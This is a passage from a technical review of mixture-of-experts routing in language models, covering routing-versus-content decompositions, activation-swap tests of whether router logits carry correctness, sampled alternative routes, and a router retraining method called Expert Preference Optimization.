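$$\Delta y = \sum_i g'_i E_i(x') - \sum_i g_i E_i(x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_i g'_i E_i(x)$, which is the new gates applied to the old hidden state, gives

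$$\Delta y = \underbrace{\sum_i (g'_i - g_i)\, E_i(x)}_{A} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_i g'_i \left(E_i(x') - E_i(x)\right)}_{B}$$

$A$, the routing term, is the effect of sending the same content through different gates. $B$, the content term, would also be present in a network without a router. When an experimenter pins the routing by copying the second run's experts and weights into the first, this adds exactly $A$ to the residual stream.

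Take the four-expert layer again, and suppose the worked example moves the token from route {1, 2}, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, to route {1, 3}, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Then

$$A = 0.02\,E_1(x) - 0.27\,E_2(x) + 0.25\,E_3(x)$$

while $B$ is 0.75 times the change in expert 1's output plus 0.25 times the change in expert 3's. If experts 2 and 3 compute nearly the same thing, $A$ almost vanishes even though the route has changed. Caruzzo and colleagues found something like this in Beyonder-4x7B, a model that its maker assembled from four separately trained networks with the same ancestor. Its gates moved by an ordinary amount, but the routing term was only 1.1–1.4% as long as the layer's output.

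In the seven models of the main comparison, the routing term was 8.5–13.9% as long as the MoE layer's output and 1.9–6.1% as long as the residual stream. The content term was 1.6 to 4.1 times as long as the routing term. The number of changed routes would have been a poor measure of these sizes. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the most experts to choose among, had one of the largest routing terms relative to the layer's output and the smallest relative to the residual stream.

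### The routing term against noise

Caruzzo and colleagues then had three models answer medical questions without the worked example, adding the recorded routing term at every MoE layer. Adding the term changed 3.1–4.0% of greedy tokens (the tokens a model outputs when it always takes the most likely one). That was 40–45% of the rate at which the worked example itself changed them, so the routing term has a real effect.

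Random vectors of the same length as the routing term reproduced 58–74% of its flip rate, or roughly 2–3% of tokens, so most of the term's effect was generic. Caruzzo and colleagues also compared each term with noise of its own length. The routing term's effect was 1.54–2.05 times as strong as the noise's, and the content term's was 5.6–80 times as strong.

Copying the routes acted largely like a random perturbation of the model, while most of the worked example's specific effect came through the content term. This is discouraging for a simple repair strategy, because the copied routes came from runs with more help in the prompt and so were a plausible source of better choices.

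However, the experiment counted changed tokens, not corrected ones. Terms added at every layer can also build up differently than in a natural run. The split is not unique either, because one could equally apply the old gates to the new hidden state. That version of the routing term has almost the same length as the original, but in a typical layer the difference between the two vectors is 36–65% as long as the original, and nobody tested the alternative's effect on the output. Finally, the experiment used only the routes that a particular prompt produced, and a better route might exist that neither run used.

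### Pairs of correct and erroneous solutions

In RouteVerify, Du and colleagues set out to measure correctness, which changed tokens do not indicate. They used 290 pairs of solutions from PRMBench, a benchmark that labels the individual steps of worked solutions. Both solutions in a pair address the same problem and share the same text up to some step, which is correct in one solution and contains the first error in the other. The model must label that step.

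The score for this judgment, positive when the model favours INCORRECT, is what Du and colleagues call the verification margin. With $I$ and $C$ standing for the token sequences of INCORRECT and CORRECT, and $|\cdot|$ for the number of tokens in each, the margin for an input $x$ is

$$M(x) = \frac{\log p(I \mid x)}{|I|} - \frac{\log p(C \mid x)}{|C|}$$

They copied activations from donor to receiver at three sites: the router logits, the MoE output (the selected experts' combined result before it is added to the residual stream) and the residual state after the layer. At a single layer, the first two sites are easy to compare with Caruzzo and colleagues' split. Replacing the router logits changes only the gates, as in the routing term, while replacing the MoE output also brings in the donor's content.

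For each site, they used the four token windows described earlier, from the step's last token to the entire step, and replaced router logits at one layer or at all MoE layers.

### T, and how an edit can fool it

The obvious test is to swap activations within a pair and see whether each judgment moves towards the other solution's label. Let $\Delta_{E \to C}$ be the change in the correct solution's margin when it receives activations from the erroneous one, and $\Delta_{C \to E}$ the change in the erroneous solution's margin after the reverse swap. Du and colleagues define

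$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{E \to C} - \Delta_{C \to E}\right)$$

If error-related activations push the correct solution's margin up, and correct ones pull the erroneous solution's margin down, then $T$ is positive.

Unfortunately, $T$ is also positive when an edit merely makes the model less sure of itself. Suppose the margins are −1 for the correct solution and +1 for the erroneous one, so the model gets both right. An edit that halves every margin, whatever the donor, leaves −0.5 and +0.5. The changes are +0.5 and −0.5, which gives

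$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5 - (-0.5)\right) = 0.5$$

although the edit transferred nothing about correctness.

In general, $2T$ is the gap between the pair's two margins before the swap minus the gap afterwards. Dividing $T$ by the original gap therefore shows how much of $T$ could come from shrinkage. The halving edit scores 0.5/2 = 0.25. An edit that removed the model's preference would score 0.5, and only an edit that reversed the gap could score more.

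### D, which holds the receiver fixed

To remove this ambiguity, Du and colleagues keep one receiver and change only the donor. They take a second pair of solutions from another problem, matched where possible for the type of error and its position. They run the receiver $r$ once with activations from that pair's erroneous solution, $E'$, and once with activations from its correct solution, $C'$:

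$$D_r = M(r \leftarrow E') - M(r \leftarrow C')$$

$D$ is the average of $D_r$ over the two receivers in the original pair. Any effect of an edit that does not depend on the donor's correctness cancels in the subtraction.

The halving edit leaves the correct solution at −0.5 with either donor and the erroneous one at +0.5 with either donor, so $D = 0$. Compare an edit that really transfers correctness, in the sense that a donor with the opposite label halves the margin and a donor with the same label leaves it alone:

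| | Margin of the correct solution | Margin of the erroneous solution |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −1 | +1 |
| Halving edit, correct donor | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Halving edit, erroneous donor | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Transferring edit, correct donor | −1 | +0.5 |
| Transferring edit, erroneous donor | −0.5 | +1 |

If donors from the same pair and donors from another problem have the same effect, $T$ is 0.5 for both edits. But $D$ is 0 for the halving edit and 0.5 for the transferring edit.

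### Router logits change the judgment more than noise does

Before any swaps, Du and colleagues checked whether the router logits contained information about correctness at all. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the logits at the step's last token and tested it on problems it had not seen. They report the AUROC, the chance that an erroneous step gets a higher error score than a correct one, where guessing gives 0.5. For the eight models with recorded activations it was between 0.80 and 0.88. A classifier that used only the words of the step reached 0.74, and the router probes beat it by 0.06–0.12 in the five models with directly comparable data. (In a separate comparison for Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, routing and text features did about equally well, at 0.78 and 0.80.)

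Swapping router logits at one layer had almost no effect. Over the whole step, its $T$ was at most 5.9% of the $T$ for swapping the residual state at that layer. Swapping router logits at every MoE layer raised this ratio to between 25% and 134%. In all nine models, all-layer routing swaps were stronger relative to residual swaps in the window around the point where the solutions diverge than in the window at the end of the step, although in GPT-OSS-120B this was mainly because the residual swaps got weaker.

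The table gives the results of replacing router logits at every MoE layer and every token of the step. Margins have different scales in different models, so the meaningful comparisons are within rows. The values for noise and for donors from another problem are calculated from the differences that Du and colleagues report.

| Model | T, donor from the same pair | T, donor from another problem | T, noise of equal size | D (95% interval) |
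|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.58 | 2.07 | 0.93 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.02) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.01) |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1.21 | 2.13 | 0.29 | 0.22 (−0.01 to 0.45) |
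| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.07) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.21 | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) |

In all nine models, real router logits shifted the judgment more than equal-sized noise did. The result is solid for eight of them. For OLMoE-1B-7B, the lower end of the interval for the difference was 0.0003, and it fell below zero when Du and colleagues left out nine pairs whose "error" was circular reasoning or redundancy.

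The noise column shows the halving problem in practice. Noise has no correctness to transfer, yet its $T$ is positive everywhere, and in OLMoE-1B-7B it is three-quarters as large as the real swap's.

Donors from another problem were more effective in eight of the nine models, although they should have been less effective if the swap worked by supplying information about the problem at hand. They also changed the router logits 1.6 to 2.3 times as much, on one measure of the average change, so a larger disturbance probably shrank the gap further. As a share of the original gap, $T$ for swaps within a pair was between 0.17 and 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the halving edit, which uses no information about the problem.

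### The effect rarely depends on the donor's correctness

When router logits are replaced at every layer, the interval for $D$ lies above zero only in GPT-OSS-20B. Du and colleagues also express $D$ as a share of $T$. The upper end of the interval for this share is below 7% in four models and below 15% in two others. The intervals for Gemma and OLMoE-1B-7B are too wide to conclude much, since they include shares of up to about 38%.

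The positive result for GPT-OSS-20B comes mostly from correct receivers, for which $D$ is 0.11, compared with 0.03 for erroneous ones. This result deserves some caution because Du and colleagues did not correct for testing nine models. If the nine tests were independent and there were no real effect, at least one interval would lie above zero about one time in five. On identical inputs, GPT-OSS-120B had a larger $T$ than GPT-OSS-20B but a $D$ of about zero, so a model whose judgment responds more to routing need not respond more to correctness.

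Gemma's result is borderline and depends on the scoring method. Its tokenizer splits INCORRECT into three tokens and CORRECT into two. The interval for $D$ just includes zero when log-probabilities are averaged per token and just excludes it when they are summed.

In the single-layer version of this test, the replacement changed the set of selected experts in 45–100% of cases, so unchanged routes don't explain the lack of an effect. Erroneous and correct donors also changed the router logits by similar amounts. The average change from erroneous donors was 0.90 to 1.09 times that from correct ones.

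### Why the test is sensitive enough

A measure that could not detect an effect would give the same null result, so Du and colleagues also applied $D$ to the other two sites. Replacing the last token's residual state at one layer gave a clearly positive $D$ for both correct and erroneous receivers in eight of the nine models, with averages from 0.07 in Nemotron-3 Nano to 0.71 in Gemma. Qwen3.6 showed no consistent effect. Replacing the MoE output gave a positive $D$ in five models. The same receivers, donors and subtraction can therefore detect a dependence on correctness when the inserted activations have one.

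The MoE output is the more informative comparison because it covers the same layer and token as the single-layer routing swap and goes through the same part of the network. The donor's correctness mattered in five models when the donor supplied the experts' results, but in none when it supplied only the gates. This fits Caruzzo and colleagues' finding that the content term depends on its direction far more than the routing term does.

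But the single-layer routing result is weak evidence by itself, because the swap barely changed the judgment and left little for the donor's correctness to influence. The all-layer swap is the fairer test of routing, but its comparison with the residual swap is less direct, since the routing swap covered the whole step and the residual swap covered only the last token. To swap a whole step, Du and colleagues align two texts of different lengths by stretching one set of positions over the other. Each token in the receiver's step therefore gets the logits of the token at the same relative position in an unrelated solution. If routing passes on correctness token by token, this alignment could scramble that information.

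### What D cannot rule out

A positive $D$ shows that the donor's label, or something correlated with it, made a difference, since erroneous steps also differ from correct ones in wording, length and content. Du and colleagues tested for this with a same-label placebo. For 195 of the receiver pairs, two separate runs happened to use different donors with the same label, so they could compare the two. They used a word-based classifier to rank the two donors by how error-like their text was, then measured whether the more error-like wording alone pushed the judgment towards INCORRECT.

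In most models, the wording placebo did not reproduce the apparent sensitivity to correctness. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the real $D$ at the residual state was 0.183 on these pairs and the placebo was −0.004. Six of eight models passed all the criteria, which Du and colleagues fixed before computing the intervals. But in OLMoE-1B-7B, the placebo was 0.111 and the real $D$ was 0.169, so much of its apparent sensitivity to correctness was associated with wording. The placebo covers only differences detectable by counting words and word pairs, so deeper differences in mathematical content could still contribute. It also covers only the residual state, so the one positive routing result, in GPT-OSS-20B, has no placebo.

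A $D$ near zero can also be misleading, because $D$ is an average and opposite effects can cancel. In a smaller experiment with 64 pairs of solutions containing naturally occurring errors, Du and colleagues inserted router logits from correct solutions into Gemma's runs on erroneous ones. The average shift in margin was 0.001, but 30 margins rose and 33 fell, by 0.111 on average. That experiment did not measure $D$, but it shows that a swap with almost no average effect can change many individual judgments. Some of those changes will be improvements, and an experimenter who could predict which ones could use the swap as a repair.

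### Readable, causally effective, correctness-carrying

These experiments separate three easily confused properties. Information about correctness is readable at a site if a probe can predict correctness from the activations there. The site is causally effective if changing its activations changes the output more than an equal-sized disturbance would. It is correctness-carrying if the output moves in different directions for activations from correct and erroneous runs. Error correction needs a correctness-carrying site. In nearly every model that Du and colleagues tested, router logits are readable and causally effective, but they are correctness-carrying in at most one or two.

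A model's router logits can reveal an error without passing it on to the layer's output, because they reflect whatever correlates with correctness in the part of the hidden state that the router reads. They include the scores of experts that the layer doesn't run, which a probe can use but which don't contribute to the layer's output. When Du and colleagues probed only the gate weights of the selected experts, the AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79, about the same as the AUROC obtained from the words of the step.

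Sharma and colleagues found that a probe could read the current nesting depth from the residual stream of their bracket networks, with a correlation of at least 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy on those versions.

Hidden states in ordinary language models, without experts, raise the same difficulty. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of a written solution to a mathematics problem. On new problems, it separated right from wrong solutions by Qwen2.5-3B with an AUROC of 0.95. They then tried to use this information in four ways:

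- Pushing the hidden state away from the probe's "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in the two models tested, and the strongest push lowered it by 6 points in the smaller one.
- Picking the solution with the lowest error score out of twelve gave 62% accuracy in the smaller model. A majority vote gave 75%, and a perfect choice would have given 88%.
- Letting the probe decide when to ask for a second attempt gained nothing.
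- Blending in hidden states from a correct solution, half and half, reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The first three results support the practical half of that claim, but the collapse to zero is poor evidence for the rest, because we learn little about what the patched state normally does from a patch that wrecks the model's output. In the larger model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47% on a small set of problems that the model solved only some of the time.

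## Whether a better route was available when the model erred

Du and colleagues found that copying routes from correct solutions rarely made other solutions correct, but they tried only the routes that their donor runs used. The model might still contain a better route that no donor run used. Yoon and colleagues looked for one by trying many alternative routes for the same token.

Misrouting, in this sense, is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. It means that another route with the same number of experts, in the same frozen model, would have given the correct next token $w$ a higher probability than the standard route, the one the router picked:

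$$p(w \mid S') > p(w \mid S_{\text{std}}), \qquad |S'| = |S_{\text{std}}| = k$$

Keeping $k$ fixed holds the amount of computation constant, and freezing the weights means that any improvement uses what the model has already learned. Taken literally, the definition fits almost every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has over a trillion possible routes per token and layer, and some of them will almost certainly do slightly better than the router's choice. It is more useful to ask how much better those routes do and whether they can be identified without knowing the correct output.

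### Sampling 32 alternatives for each token

Yoon and colleagues took their correct tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B's own solutions to 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, using one correct solution per problem.

They drew 32 alternative routes at each token from the 32 experts with the highest router logits. They used Gumbel-top-$k$ sampling, which adds a random number to every logit and selects the $k$ experts with the highest totals. Each random number is $-\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. With this noise, each expert's chance of having the highest total equals its softmax probability. Selecting the top $k$ totals is equivalent to drawing $k$ experts one after another by softmax probability without replacement, as *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) explains.

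The method favors experts with higher router logits but does not always choose the standard route. In the four-expert layer, with logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, it draws the standard route {1, 2} 43% of the time, {1, 3} 39%, {2, 3} 10%, {1, 4} 5%, and each of the other two routes about 1%.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, those preferences are strong only among the highest-ranked experts. In *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the router's softmax scores over layers and tokens. The average score fell by more than 3.9 percentage points from the first-ranked expert to the fifth, but by less than 1.5 points from the fifth to the thirty-second. The sampled routes probably differ mostly in the lower-ranked experts, whose scores are nearly tied.

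Yoon and colleagues tested each sampled route separately, at one token and one layer. They sorted the tokens by the mean probability the 32 alternatives assigned to the correct token: Confident (above 0.9), Ambiguous (above 0.5 and up to 0.9) and Fragile (0.5 or less). Sorting by the alternatives was sensible, because selecting tokens on which the standard route did badly would in itself have made the alternatives look better.

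### The hardest 7% of tokens

These results are for the model's final layer. The last column gives the rates for a route ranked at random among the 33 candidates.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% | |
| Standard route ranks first | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Standard route in top five | 68.8% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 15.2% |
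| Standard route in top ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Correct token's probability, standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% | |
| Correct token's probability, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% | |

The route hardly matters on Confident tokens, since every candidate does well. On Fragile tokens, the best route gives the correct token a probability 20.4 percentage points higher than the standard route does. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is "uninformative" on these tokens.

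The random-ranking column suggests that the router picks an ordinary route on hard tokens, not an especially bad one. On Fragile tokens, the standard route comes first less often than chance but reaches the top ten more often, as a middling route would. The sampled routes scatter around the standard one, so it may rarely give the highest or lowest probability. Yoon and colleagues also report that the standard route's probability closely follows the alternatives' average at every level of difficulty.

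### Other layers, benchmarks and models

The gap on Fragile tokens was 11.4 points at the first layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12.8 at a middle layer and 20.4 at the last. Yoon and colleagues note that this increase is consistent with the last layer having no later routing to correct a poor choice. At the two earlier layers, the standard route was among the top five for 21% and 19% of Fragile tokens, somewhat above the 15% expected by chance.

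The final-layer gap was nearly the same on other benchmarks. It was 19.4 points on AIME and 19.0 on HMMT, two mathematics competitions for school students, and 21.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The AIME and HMMT figures come from only ten solutions each.

The models differ more than the benchmarks do. This table covers Fragile tokens in MATH solutions, at each model's final layer:

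| Model | Share of tokens | Standard route first | In top ten | Probability, standard route | Probability, best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 40.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8% | 1.8% | 44.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 42.6% | 67.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14.8% | 6.4% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 78.1% |
| Random ranking | | 3.0% | 30.3% | | |

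OLMoE-1B-7B doesn't fit the general claim. Its standard route ranks first, and in the top ten, about twice as often as chance would predict. On Fragile tokens, the alternatives' mean probability is by definition at most 50%, while OLMoE's standard route averages 57.3%, so its router clearly does better than the typical alternative. The best of 32 alternatives is still 20.8 points better than the router's choice.

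### Why the best of 32 looks good

The gap between the standard route and the best one depends partly on how many routes the experimenter tries, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean the router is poor. Suppose the alternatives' probabilities are normally distributed around the standard route's, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of 32 alternatives would then lie, on average, about 2.07 standard deviations above the standard route, which would account for the whole 20-point gap. The best of eight would lie 1.42 standard deviations above it, and the best of a thousand 3.24.

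*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a similar problem. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, because the choice favours options whose value was overestimated. But the 60.6% contains no comparable estimation error, since it is the average probability that the model actually gives the correct tokens under the best routes. The error can enter later, when someone infers from a higher probability for this token that the route is better for this position in the text.

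Suppose a solution could continue equally well with "So" or "Thus", and the model gives each a probability of 0.4. One alternative route changes these to 0.6 and 0.2, and another to 0.2 and 0.6. The first route counts as better if the solution happens to continue with "So", and the second if it continues with "Thus". Either way the token counts as misrouted, although neither route improves the solution.

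The origin of the solutions makes this a serious worry, because the model wrote them itself using its standard routes. Let $p$ be its next-token distribution under the standard route, and $q$ the distribution under an alternative that someone commits to before seeing the token. If the model samples from $p$, the alternative changes the average loss by

$$\sum_w p(w)\left(-\log q(w)\right) - \sum_w p(w)\left(-\log p(w)\right) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)} \ge 0$$

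The inequality is a standard result (Gibbs' inequality). It implies that no route fixed in advance can lower the average loss on text sampled this way. Any reduction found by trying 32 routes would come entirely from choosing a route after seeing the losses.

The real experiment differs from this idealised case. Yoon and colleagues kept only solutions with the right answer, which makes good tokens somewhat more common than under $p$, so some routes may truly be better. Sampling settings that favour likely tokens would also break the equality. But a correct solution can still contain poor or arbitrary tokens, and Yoon and colleagues warn that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the token was "a fortunate sample".

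A held-out check would choose the route on one set of data and test it on another. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls using the same data for both circular analysis, or double dipping. An experimenter could generate many continuations from the same position, choose a route using half of those that reach the right answer, and measure its loss on the other half. A better test would force that route and count how many new continuations end in the right answer. If the route still had an advantage, it would suit the position and not just one token. Yoon and colleagues report no such test of individual routes, nor do they compare the best of 32 routes with the best of 32 random disturbances of equal size.

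The same problem affects a more striking result in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025). The paper used the correct answer to each test question to find the routing weights that minimised the loss on it. These "oracle" weights raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 67.6% to 81.1% in OLMoE and from 74.0% to 83.8% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The difference is better evidence of how far routing can push a model towards a known answer than of a shortfall in the trained routers, though Li and colleagues treat it as the latter.

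### Better routing specified in advance

One way to avoid hindsight is to specify good routing before looking at any losses. Ordinary text offers no ground truth for the best route, so Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a setting with a plausible one in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models with a single MoE layer on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. A reference router reserved four of the 32 experts for each language.

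Applying this rule to the half of the tokens that most clearly belonged to one language gave a lower loss than any learned router tested, but applying it to every token did worse than learned routing. The first result is good evidence that learned routers can end up with worse routing than is possible. However, the experts were trained alongside the reference router, so the result doesn't show that a finished model contains better routes it isn't using.

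Other evidence suggests that one layer's route often matters little. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the router with uniformly random choices, one layer at a time, in the deeper half of three models. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.0–1.6 points (from 73.02% to 72.06% for Qwen3-30B-A3B). Averaging over layers could hide a larger effect at the last one, but the result is a reason not to assume that a 20-point gap on 7% of tokens means many wrong answers were avoidable.

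### Why training doesn't compare routes

Yoon and colleagues trace misrouting to a gap in the training signal. For a fixed route $S$, raising the logit $s_j$ of a selected expert raises that expert's gate weight at the others' expense:

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial s_j} = g_i\left(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - g_j\right) \quad \text{for } i, j \in S$$

The layer's output $y$ therefore changes at the rate $g_j(E_j(x) - y)$. By the chain rule, the loss $C$ changes at the rate

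$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j \, \nabla_y C \cdot \left(E_j(x) - y\right) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin S \end{cases}$$

Training therefore raises a selected expert's logit if the expert's output would lower the loss more than the current mixture does. An unselected expert never runs, and its logit doesn't appear in the output.

In the four-expert layer, let $-\nabla_y C \cdot E_i(x)$ measure how useful expert $i$'s output is, and suppose it is 0.2 for expert 1, 0.1 for expert 2 and 0.9 for expert 3. The current mixture of experts 1 and 2 scores 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17. Training raises expert 1's logit and lowers expert 2's by the same amount, and does not change expert 3's. As expert 2's logit falls, expert 3 may replace it in the route. Expert 3's usefulness does not affect this update, so the replacement would happen just as readily if that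 usefulness were −0.9.

Some models apply the softmax to all $N$ logits before selection, which gives an unselected expert's logit a gradient of $-g_j \nabla_y C \cdot y$ instead of zero, where $g_j$ is the expert's softmax probability. This gradient does not depend on $E_j(x)$, so it carries no information about whether that expert would have helped. The router can learn about an expert only indirectly, from other tokens routed to it.

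Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, make the same diagnosis and write down the missing part. If a router samples its route from a distribution $\pi$, the gradient of the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S \sim \pi}\left[\left(C(S) - b\right) \nabla \log \pi(S) + \nabla C(S)\right]$$

where $b$ is the average loss on the other examples in the batch. The second term is the usual gradient, which reweights the selected experts. The first makes a route more likely when its loss is below $b$, so it does teach the router which experts to select. Estimates of this term are noisy, and Gong and colleagues scale it down to limit the noise.

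Another remedy, DenseMixer, sends gradients to all experts during training and leaves routing unchanged when the model is in use, according to *ProbMoE* (2026). Its formula requires computing every expert's output, which *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) gives as the reason typical training neglects the routing gradient.

Most MoE training also includes load balancing, which keeps the router from sending nearly everything to a few experts. A common version adds the penalty $\lambda N \sum_i f_i \bar{p}_i$ to the loss. Here $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all selections in a batch, $\bar{p}_i$ is its average softmax probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For one token with softmax probabilities $p_i$, in a batch of $T$ tokens, the penalty's gradient with respect to $s_i$ is

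$$\frac{\lambda N}{T} \, p_i \left(f_i - \sum_j p_j f_j\right)$$

This pushes the token away from busy experts and towards idle ones. It can lead the router to try more experts, but the formula doesn't include those experts' outputs or the loss they would have produced. It can also work against good routing. Falke and colleagues found that balancing within a single text conflicts with specialisation, because it spreads closely related tokens over different experts. Balancing over many texts at once reduced the conflict.

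The derivation shows how poor routes could persist through training, but not that the missing signal caused the rankings in the tables. Showing that would require comparing similar models trained with and without the signal.

### Expert Preference Optimization

Yoon and colleagues then tested whether a router could learn from the missing comparisons. Their method, Expert Preference Optimization (EPO), retrains only the final layer's router. They applied it to two models, using about 2,200 correct solutions to MATH problems for each. EPO skips tokens to which the model already assigns a probability of about 90% or more (a loss of 0.1 nats or less).

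For each remaining token, EPO takes the router's current route as the rejected route $S^-$. It samples 32 alternatives for Qwen3-30B-A3B, or 16 for GPT-OSS-20B, and takes the one with the lowest loss as the preferred route $S^+$. If no alternative beats the current route, the token has no effect on training. Otherwise EPO minimises

$$-\Delta \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(S^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(S^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S^-)}\right)$$

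Here $\Delta$ is the difference in loss between the two routes, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The router being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. Each router scores a route by multiplying the softmax probabilities of the experts in that route. The form comes from Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

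The expression is simpler than it looks. Both routes contain $k$ experts, so the softmax denominators cancel, as do the experts that the routes share. If $\delta_i$ is the change in expert $i$'s logit since training began, what remains inside $\sigma$ is

$$\beta\left(\sum_{i \in S^+ \setminus S^-} \delta_i - \sum_{i \in S^- \setminus S^+} \delta_i\right)$$

If the preferred route replaces expert 2 with expert 3, EPO raises expert 3's logit and lowers expert 2's. It makes larger changes when the replacement reduced the loss by more.

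EPO still uses the correct token to choose each preferred route, so many of its preferences may reflect luck. But a router's only input is the hidden state, so it can't learn preferences that the hidden state doesn't predict. An improvement on new problems, with ordinary top-$k$ routing and no access to the answers, would therefore be a partial held-out check on whether the preferences reflect more than luck.

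### Small gains on competition problems

Yoon and colleagues tested the updated models on 60 AIME problems and 30 HMMT problems, with 160 attempts at each. If $c$ of a problem's $n$ attempts are correct, they estimate its pass@K as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

which is the chance that $K$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include at least one correct one. With 16 correct attempts out of 160, pass@1 is 10% and pass@8 is about 58%.

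For both models and both competitions, the updated router's pass@K was slightly higher than the original's at most values of $K$, but the 95% intervals were separate at only some values. Yoon and colleagues call the shifts small and present them as a check that better routing is reachable, not as a practical method.

The intervals also don't account for the choice of problems, so they are narrower than a reader might assume. Yoon and colleagues computed them by simulating new attempts at the same problems. With only 30 HMMT problems, one problem going from never solved to always solved would raise the average by 3.3 points.

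A more important gap is the lack of a comparison with ordinary training of the same router on the same correct solutions. Without it, the gain might come entirely from the extra mathematics training rather than from comparing routes. Results from other studies don't settle this. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only the routers of three models on question-answering and coding data. Average accuracy fell in all three, for instance from 43.3% to 40.1% in GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues, using different training data and benchmarks, found that plain router tuning raised the average for Qwen3-30B-A3B from 74.0% to 75.8%.

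### What the updated router changed

Yoon and colleagues also repeated their analysis of routes with the updated router, first on solutions that the original model had written and then on solutions that the updated model wrote itself:

| | Original router, original solutions | Updated router, original solutions | Updated router, its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: share of tokens | 73.2% | 74.5% | 75.8% |
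| Confident: selected route ranks first | 42.7% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| Confident: probability, selected route | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Ambiguous: selected route ranks first | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Ambiguous: probability, selected route | 77.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Fragile: share of tokens | 9.8% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Fragile: selected route ranks first | 0.6% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Fragile: probability, selected route | 37.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
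| Fragile: probability, best route | 56.6% | 56.8% | 59.5% |

Yoon and colleagues emphasise the better rankings on Ambiguous and Fragile tokens. They discount the drop on Confident tokens, which is reasonable because the probabilities there barely changed. But on the original solutions, the correct token's probability on Fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap to the best route grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points. Even the improved first-place rate of 1.9% is below the 3.0% expected by chance.

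Some tokens moved between groups, which complicates the comparison. Weighted by group size, the average probability on the same text was about 89.6% with the original router and 89.8% with the updated one, so the update made almost no overall difference.

Both comparisons are biased, because a model's own routing has an advantage on text that the model sampled. This advantage may explain part of the fall to 35.0% on the original model's solutions and part of the rise to 39.0% on the updated model's solutions. Correct solutions written by people or by an unrelated model would be a fairer test of both routers.

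## Choosing a new route without knowing the answer

Yoon and colleagues could recognise a better route because they already had the correct token. Someone using a model to get an answer doesn't have that token, so they need another signal for deciding which positions to edit and which experts to choose there.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to get that signal from four sources: similar questions that the model has answered correctly, the text it is currently processing, statistics on when each expert runs, and the router's own uncertainty. They mostly address which route to choose, and tend to edit every position, or one fixed in advance, rather than locate an error first. Gu found that a thin router margin does not predict whether changing the route will help.

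### Questions the model has already answered

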